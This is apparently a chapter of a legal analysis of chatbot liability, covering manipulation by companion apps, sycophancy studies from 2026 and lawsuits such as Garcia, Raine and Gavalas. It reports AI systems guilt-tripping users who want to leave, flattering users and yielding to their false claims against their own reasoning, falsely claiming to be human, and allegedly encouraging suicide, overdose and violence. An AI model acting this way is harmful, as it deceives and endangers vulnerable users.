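Other experiments tested whether a chatbot can keep people talking after they have decided to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, and others described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never responded manipulatively.

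The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of conversations that continued after manipulative replies, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

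People chatted for an extra 80 seconds without enjoying it more. That is harmless in itself, but it separates time spent from user approval more clearly than anything in the ChatGPT case. In a further experiment, people who read the "one more thing" message found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or speak badly of it. The tactic would therefore look like a success to a company that tracked only usage, cancellations and complaints.

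The audit cannot show why the apps behaved this way. A company may have instructed its model to discourage goodbyes or trained it on usage data, but a model playing a clingy character might produce the same lines by imitating fiction. The contrast with Flourish suggests that a company can avoid the behavior, whatever the cause.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but research published in 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has been steadily shrinking across the industry.

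*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to draw out flattery or agreement. On a scale from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42, while the generation between them did clearly worse. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also the main judge of the replies. Keough found no sign that it favored its own generation, but the difference between the first and last models is too small to mean much.

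The more useful result is that adding one plain instruction to put truth above agreement and challenge false premises cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. For prompts that demanded praise, the score fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Like Snap's 35 mph cap, the instruction is an alternative design that is easy to implement. A model with this instruction might also contradict people who are right, which Keough did not measure.

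In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as true.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
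| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include some cases, between 2% and 8%, in which the model never gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, including its own, but a human checker agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how stoplights detect cars, but someone attached to a dangerous plan might. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes for only five turns would have found no failures.

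Tang and colleagues could also read the written reasoning of some models. In 50% to 89% of the failures they analyzed, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. The researchers conclude that the model "chooses to please a user", which goes further than the evidence. The reasoning shows that the right answer was available, but not whether training on approval is why the reply didn't give it.

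The test didn't include older models, so its results can't establish a trend, but they do show that sycophancy was still common in 2026 when users persisted.

### Comparison with Snapchat's trophies

Snap decided what would earn a trophy, and users had to guess. When a company trains a model on user approval, users give the reward and the company adjusts the model towards whatever earns it, including things that nobody at the company has listed. OpenAI chose the signals, their weights and the version to release, but it did not choose to endorse any particular plan. This makes a plaintiff's argument harder to explain to a jury, because someone suing over sycophancy would have to point to a weighting and a decision to launch, whereas the Maynards could point to a number on a screen.

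Before a launch, however, OpenAI can measure more than Snap could. It can give the old and new versions of a model the same thousand risky plans and count how often each version encourages the user. Snap had no equally safe way to test what teenagers would do in cars. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such tests were feasible by April 2025. After a launch, OpenAI's advantage is less clear. Snap's app calculated the user's speed, so it measured the dangerous act itself. OpenAI may have a record of the plan and ChatGPT's reply, but usually not of what the user did next.

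OpenAI could foresee sycophancy in general. Fortune reported that the company's rules for its models already barred them from flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". However, she had been most concerned about people in poor mental health, rather than swimmers or drivers.

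A speed display has one obvious danger, whereas a chatbot's tendency to agree could encourage anything from quitting a job to stopping medication. Whether OpenAI could foresee a particular injury may therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the risk. It is easy to foresee that some users will act on bad encouragement, but OpenAI has a much better defense if the court defines the risk as a user drowning in a lake at night.

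That defense weakened on 2 May 2025, when OpenAI published its longer account of the failure and listed "risky behavior" among the safety concerns. Justice Colvin reasoned in the Maynards' case that a company that keeps updating its app can learn from how people use it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and a plaintiff could use the May account as evidence of what the company knew when it released any later version.

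## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a chatbot is a product

On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida let Megan Garcia sue the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to artificial characters, over her son's death. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app could count as a product for Garcia's claims about its design. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the characters' words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The two sides settled in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered either question.

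### The app and the lawsuit

The facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) are Garcia's allegations, because Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided only a motion to dismiss. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. He spent more time alone in his room and quit his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character and died by suicide.

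Garcia objected to how the company had built the app as well as to what the characters wrote. Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, and users could not report problems or exclude indecent content. Its characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", showed the dots that normally mean a person is typing, and, when asked, often insisted that they were real people. Some presented themselves as licensed therapists. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticized a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

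She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied the company with cloud computing from 2023. In August 2024 it rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

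Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway agreed that publishing similar technology would not make Google responsible, but Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the model itself and supplied hardware the app needed to run. Conway found these allegations sufficient for a claim that Google had made a component of a defective product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worried that any developer who supplies a model for someone else's app might now be strictly liable for the harm it does. Many apps run on models from a few developers, so this would have wide effects, although Garcia would still have had to prove that Google's contribution made the app defective.

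Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the seller took every reasonable care. Strict liability applies only to products, so the parties argued over whether the chatbot was one. Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on that question. Under Florida law, a duty arises when someone creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Conway held that the defendants had allegedly done this by releasing the app. The court in the KHJ contest case reasoned similarly.

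Garcia also claimed that the company should have warned her, and that she would have kept Sewell off the app if it had. Such a warning could do more good than Snap's "DO NOT Snap and drive" because it would reach a parent who could act on it and had no wish to use the app. Conway dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Design defects and ideas

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway started from the usual rule that courts do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but she found that courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. She relied partly on a 2022 Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose driver had hit the plaintiff while allegedly distracted by the company's app. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea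 it conveyed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app.

Design is easier to separate from content in Lyft's case, because a notification can distract a driver regardless of its wording. A chatbot's output is almost entirely words, so many of its design features appear as words. The table sorts Garcia's main complaints by whether the company could have addressed them without changing what the characters say.

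| Alleged defect | Possible fix | Does the fix change what characters say? |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Confirm ages at sign-up | No |
| No way to report problems | Add a reporting button | No |
| Typing dots | Remove them | No |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Add a filter | Yes |
| "Uhm" and other human mannerisms | Train the model to write plainly | Yes, but only the style |
| Characters claim to be real people | Train them to admit that they are software | Yes |

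Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is doubtful even for the age check, the clearest design feature on the list. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so a check that enforced the rating would have admitted a 14-year-old. Garcia would have had to argue that the company should also have set a higher minimum age. The mannerisms and the claims to be real better explain why Sewell became so attached to a character, but they are also the hardest features to separate from expression.

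Goldman thinks the line between design and ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to the lower half of the table but not the upper half, because a company can add a reporting button without deciding what its characters should say. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, so that argument no longer works as an absolute rule.

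### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men the law stopped her from serving.

But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared Character.AI's characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through elements such as dialogue and plot, and that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot) do the same. She relied on a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Justice Barrett asked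 whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example than like software carrying out a human choice.

Conway's reasoning does not fit the argument she had just allowed the company to make. Barrett asked whether the platform was expressing anything, but a right to receive speech belongs to the listener. Conway herself quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, the ban would raise a free-speech problem even though no person wrote the criticism.

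Other critics agreed. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate, and Goldman thought it obvious that strings of words are speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asked Conway to let an appeals court decide the question immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early rulings on a new technology shape later ones and that delay would discourage protected expression.

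Calling the output speech would not have settled the case. A First Amendment defense had failed in the KHJ case, even though the station's broadcasts were clearly speech. Garcia argued that the amendment would not protect the chatbot's outputs even if they were speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). The defense would probably have been stronger against her complaints about what the characters said than against those about age checks and reporting.

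### The settlement

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. KION reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

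Nobody therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Causation would have been difficult for both sides. The defendants could have pointed to his diagnoses, and Garcia could have answered that his condition got worse after he began using the app and that his therapist was treating him without knowing about it. The messages would have been much better evidence than anyone had in the Speed Filter cases, because they recorded what the product sent the user just before he died. Other judges can follow Conway's order, but it does not bind them because it is a trial court's ruling.

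### The mushroom guide and the compass

The main precedent against treating a chatbot's words as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that it misidentified some of the deadliest species. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them. In the court's opinion, Sneed (1991) reasoned that a book consists of paper and print, which may be a product, and of ideas and expression, which are not, and that strict liability for ideas could deter people from sharing them.

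The plaintiffs offered to limit the rule to books that teach a dangerous physical activity. Sneed thought this limit would not hold, because ideas are so often linked to action. He had more trouble with their comparison to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. In one of those cases, a Bonanza Airlines crew was using Jeppesen's charts when their plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone on board, according to Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*. Sneed said that charts were technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be treated like the compass.

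Bexis (2023), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, calls *Winter* the most widely followed decision limiting product liability to tangible things. Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, considers it artificial to separate a recipe from its cookbook, or software from its disk. Sneed's own example shows how hard it is to separate content from object, since a chart injures people through the information on it, much as the mushroom guide did.

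Chatbot advice can be more like the guide or more like the compass, depending on what the user asks. Suppose a forager asks a chatbot how to recognize a death cap and gets a wrong description. She still has to compare that description with the mushroom in her hand, as the readers in *Winter* did. But if she uploads a photo, asks whether the mushroom is safe to eat and gets the answer "yes", the chatbot has made the identification for her, and she relies on it as a hiker relies on a compass reading.

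Encouragement is harder to classify because there is often no correct answer about whether to give it. Sensible people could disagree about whether a strong swimmer should cross a lake at night. But a tester can check for sycophancy without settling that question by describing the same swim twice, first as someone eager to go and then as someone hoping to be talked out of it. If the chatbot supports the swim only in the first case, its advice depends on what the user wants to hear. This resembles the defect in a compass that points wherever the hiker wants to go.

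A company's own standards can also help to identify a defect. Sneed quotes a California court that criticized a chart for leaving out the highest ground near a landing site, "contrary to its own design standards". When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, its rules already prohibited its models from flattering users, so a plaintiff could argue that the model similarly failed to meet the company's own standards.

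Sneed's worry about cost still applies. Unlike a chart, which has one narrow use, a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and strict liability for every wrong answer would give its maker good reason to make it refuse all questions about mushrooms. Negligence fits better because the forager would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing the model without testing it on photographs of poisonous species.

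*Winter* is also a weaker defense against a negligence claim. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books, and Putnam had neither written nor edited this one. A chatbot company has no outside author who should have checked what its chatbot says. Sneed also considered the KHJ contest nothing like a publisher's work, partly because live broadcasts had intensified the chase. A chatbot that urges a user on during a conversation resembles those broadcasts more than a printed book does.

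Garcia's case was less like the compass example than the forager's would be. Sewell was not asking the Daenerys character for a measurement, and its messages were closer to fiction, although unlike a novel, it replied to him. *Winter* would therefore have been a serious obstacle to strict liability for the characters' words, but not to Garcia's claims about age checks or reporting.

### Who provides the information when a model writes it

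Conway did not discuss Section 230. The argument that it does not protect a chatbot's maker has three premises:

1. Section 230 covers only information provided by "another information content provider".
2. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it.
3. The company that trains and runs a chatbot is at least partly responsible for creating what the chatbot writes.

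If all three are true, the company is a provider of the chatbot's replies and has no immunity for them. The first two come from the wording of the statute, so the dispute is mostly about the third. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI output, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same from the bench in 2023, though neither his remark nor Cox's binds a court. GZERO Media reports that Gorsuch said AI now "generates poetry" and so does more than pick or digest what others have written.

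A company could dispute the third premise by arguing that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered before, and are still responsible for what they say. This is a good reply, though Baughman has an interest in it because her firm represents an activist who is suing Google over a chatbot's statements. The company's argument is stronger if the chatbot quotes an existing web page word for word, since somebody else did provide that text.

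The company has a stronger argument for attributing the chatbot's reply to the user's prompt. Suppose a driver types that he plans to reach 110 mph tonight and asks for encouragement, and the chatbot tells him he will be fine. He supplied the plan and requested the tone, but the chatbot added the assurance, which is what a lawsuit would be about. The company could much more plausibly call the reply his if he had only asked the chatbot to translate his boast into Spanish.

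Character.AI's users also contribute, because they can create characters by writing a name, a description and a definition, then share them. A company could argue that the user who created a character provided the character's later output. But Garcia alleged that such characters still rely mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data, and under the second premise partial responsibility is enough.

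Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts will extend Section 230 as far as possible to protect chatbot companies, and that some have protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Neutrality has mattered in cases such as *Dyroff*, where software recommended or sorted what people had posted, but it is much less relevant when the software writes the text, as a chatbot does.

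The most relevant ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, which a federal court in California ruled on on 24 March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes this case and *Suddeth v. Meta*, both of which concerned fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. The *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had turned the scammers' instructions into new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced those words without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that they were "still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth* under Section 230 because those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had amplified ads the scammers wrote.

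*Bouck* is one trial judge's decision about an advertising tool, based on unproven allegations. Its reasoning should apply at least as well to a chatbot, because an advertiser can review an ad before running it, while a chatbot's reply goes straight to the user. The plaintiffs got past Section 230, but Seeborg dismissed their case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false ads, their state-law claims were really about false statements in the sale of securities, and a federal statute barred such claims.

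Other courts have not settled the matter. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed a defamation suit over Google's Bard chatbot to proceed on ordinary defamation principles and left the novel AI questions for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That August, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the status of chatbot output under Section 230 as an issue of first impression, meaning one that courts have not yet resolved.

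Even if a court rejected the third premise, claims like Garcia's about age checks might survive under *Lemmon*, because they concern the company's own design. The Ninth Circuit barred a similar claim against Grindr, but there the danger came from other users. On a companion app, the child is talking to the company's software, so the company would not have to monitor other users' messages.

To claim Section 230, a company must argue that somebody else provided the chatbot's words, but its First Amendment defense is strongest if the words are its own. Goldman noticed that the defendants in *Garcia* avoided choosing between these positions by relying on users' right to receive the output, which let them argue that the output was speech without saying whose it was.

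## Chatbots accused of encouraging dangerous acts

The lawsuits that most resemble the Speed Filter cases accuse a company of releasing a chatbot that urged someone to do something physically dangerous. The main one is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old after his suicide. In December 2026 it was still before a San Francisco court along with many similar suits, and none of them appears to have reached a jury. The chatbot's messages are often well documented. The parties mostly disagree about whether those messages changed what the person did and whether the company took reasonable care.

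### Alexa's coin challenge

An earlier incident, in December 2021, injured nobody. A ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge, and it told her to touch a coin to the prongs of a partly inserted plug, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). The Express Tribune's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with a coin* (2021) reports that her mother, Kristin Livdahl, stepped in, though she thought her daughter was too clever to have tried it. Livdahl posted a screenshot of the device's activity log. Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old to put coin in plug* reports that Amazon said it had corrected the problem as soon as it learned of it.

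Alexa reportedly took the challenge from a web article that warned readers about it. If the girl had been hurt, Amazon could have argued that Section 230 protected it because the article's author had provided the words. Her family would have had a good counterargument, because Amazon's software had turned the author's warning into an instruction.

The incident is less like the Speed Filter than it first appears. Alexa offered the girl no reward, and nothing suggests that Amazon designed it to make dares more exciting. Amazon also had only one bad answer to remove. Sycophancy is harder to fix because a chatbot trained on user approval can encourage a plan that isn't on any web page.

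### The man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey with cognitive impairments. In 2025 he exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot based on a character the company had created with Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* dates the incident to 25 March and places the supposed apartment in New York.

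He packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. A tracking device recorded him travelling about two miles to a Rutgers University parking lot, a little after 9:15 p.m., according to a Reuters account quoted by FlowingData (2025). He had fallen and was not breathing when an ambulance arrived. He died three days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

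His family gave Reuters the transcripts, which are good evidence of the chatbot's invitation and its claims to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people, according to RNZ (2025), which republished the Reuters investigation.

Wongbandue would very likely have stayed home that evening without the invitation. Proximate cause is more doubtful. Visiting someone in New York is not dangerous for most people, and he could have fallen on the way to a shop. The radio station KHJ, by comparison, ran a contest that listeners could hardly win without driving fast. But the people most likely to believe that a chatbot is a real woman include people who are confused, and Meta could expect some of them to be unsafe traveling alone at night. A court that described the risk this way could find that the fall was foreseeable.

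Meta could also easily have kept the chatbot from giving out a street address. Even people who enjoy a fictional character that never admits to being software don't need it to do that. Wongbandue's daughter Julie told Reuters that she could understand a company trying to grab a user's attention, but that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane". Flirting keeps people looking at a screen, but the invitation gave Wongbandue a reason to leave the house. Like a snap showing 100 mph, the promised reward was available only to someone who took the risk, and in his case it did not exist.

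### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, 36. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport and told him to leave no records or witnesses (O'Brien, 2026). According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, Gemini allegedly convinced Jonathan that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love and that he had to lead a war to free it. It also allegedly persuaded him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. The airport mission failed, and Gemini then allegedly urged him to take his own life. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025, and his father found his body days later.

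Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

Google's reply and the father's allegations could both be accurate, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the war in the next. The reminder that Gemini was an AI would have done little good, because it was consistent with Jonathan's alleged belief that an AI had become conscious and loved him. The same reminder might have kept Wongbandue at home. A warning has to contradict what the user believes, so one standard message can't work for everyone.

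The alleged encouragement also goes further than in the Speed Filter cases. Snap gave drivers a reason to speed but left them to choose when and where. Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan the goal, the place and the reason for acting. If the transcript confirms this, Google will find it hard to argue that his decision to go to the airport was independent of its product. Google could more plausibly argue that his illness would have led him somewhere similar without Gemini.

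### Drug and medical advice from ChatGPT

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, a year later. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot "actively recommended" a mixture on the day he overdosed.

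When Nelson first asked about using drugs safely, ChatGPT refused to answer, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The refusal is evidence that OpenAI already had a safer design. OpenAI could argue that refusing isn't always safer, since someone who has decided to take drugs may get worse information elsewhere, and frank advice about dangers can save lives. That would be a good defense if ChatGPT warned Nelson against the mixture, but it would not help much if ChatGPT recommended it.

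Snap could say that everybody knows driving at 100 mph is dangerous. OpenAI can't easily say that Nelson understood the risk and accepted it because, unlike McGee, he allegedly asked the product what was safe and got bad advice. A jury might still assign him a good part of the fault for choosing to take drugs.

The parents also want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a newer feature that offers medical help, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*. A pause would affect every user of the feature, and a 2025 death involving GPT-4o is weak evidence about a product OpenAI launched later. The parents would need to show that the newer feature makes the same kind of mistake.

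Two more suits concern ordinary medical questions. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, which they blame on ChatGPT's advice about her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation may be easier to prove in these cases than in suicide cases, because a doctor can testify about what prompt treatment would have done, and the pastor, who survived, can explain in court why he waited.

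### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria, filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him and coached him towards suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to detect and stop dangerous conversations.

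Their complaints about ChatGPT's design overlap with those in seven other suits. A petition by the lawyers in those suits, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), lists the features that allegedly made users dependent:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- a tendency to keep conversations going
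- availability at any hour, so that the chatbot could replace other people.

Some of these features are much more plausible defects than others. Users expect software to work at any hour, and someone in distress at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. Memory could even make ChatGPT safer, because an earlier mention of self-harm could prompt a more cautious answer to a later ambiguous question. The Raines would do better to argue that OpenAI used memory to make ChatGPT more personal without also using it to recognize danger.

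Sycophancy is a better candidate, since OpenAI's rules already prohibited it and the company has admitted that GPT-4o was too sycophantic. But the timing limits how much the admission helps the Raines. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the update it then withdrew, and the March version, which Altman also called too sycophantic, came out only weeks before his death. To show sycophancy in the months before that, the Raines need evidence from the conversations or from OpenAI's internal tests.

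The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. They say its rules once directed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that in 2024 OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation. If so, OpenAI had already used an alternative design and abandoned it. The company could reply that refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager may leave him alone when he most needs help. That is plausible, and many counselors would probably agree. The change would look much worse if OpenAI made it without testing what ChatGPT would say over a long conversation.

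OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It argued that Adam's full chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI further argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

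### The coordinated cases

A dispute over which judge should hear *Raine* delayed a decision on whether the parents' allegations amount to a valid claim. The lawyers who had filed the seven other suits on 6 November 2025 asked the California courts to put all eight cases before one judge. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. The Raines had sued ten weeks before anyone else in the group and had the most to lose from waiting.

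Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, when there were 12 cases. He also paused the cases until the new judge took over, so OpenAI could not challenge the complaints until then. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" and not a product in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), so whether ChatGPT is a product will be one of the first disputes.

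Coordination saves money because OpenAI's engineers have to testify only once about how they built GPT-4o. It also suits a defendant that wants more time. All eight original cases concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, so evidence about that model should be useful in all of them. But most of the causation disputes depend on evidence about the individual users, which won't be useful across all the cases.

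Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones, and expects the new cases to join the others, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In March, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) had suggested that rulings in such cases might become safety standards in practice. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

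### Violence against other people

Wentworth Maynard had never used the app that allegedly led McGee to speed, and Suzanne Adams, 83, was in a similar position. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). First County Bank is pursuing the case.

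Soelberg's crime is a much more serious intervening act than McGee's speeding, and OpenAI will argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The plaintiffs can answer with the argument that worked for the Maynards in Georgia, where a later act does not break the causal chain if the defendant's own conduct triggered it. Much therefore depends on the exact wording of a few messages. The killing looks remote if ChatGPT merely agreed that people were watching him, but the danger to his mother was much easier to foresee if it told him she was one of them.

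Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed this suit to continue. OpenAI had argued only that the federal case should give way to the one in state court, and Seeborg found "doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Headlines such as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* make the ruling sound more important than it was.

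One of his reasons is relevant to the merits, however. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI might come out differently for self-harm than for harm to others. The two estates also have to prove different causal links, Adams's between ChatGPT and the killing and Soelberg's between ChatGPT and his suicide. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg killed himself because of what he had just done.

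In seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, families allege that OpenAI gave the shooter a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. They also allege that the company failed to tell the authorities after it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public reports.

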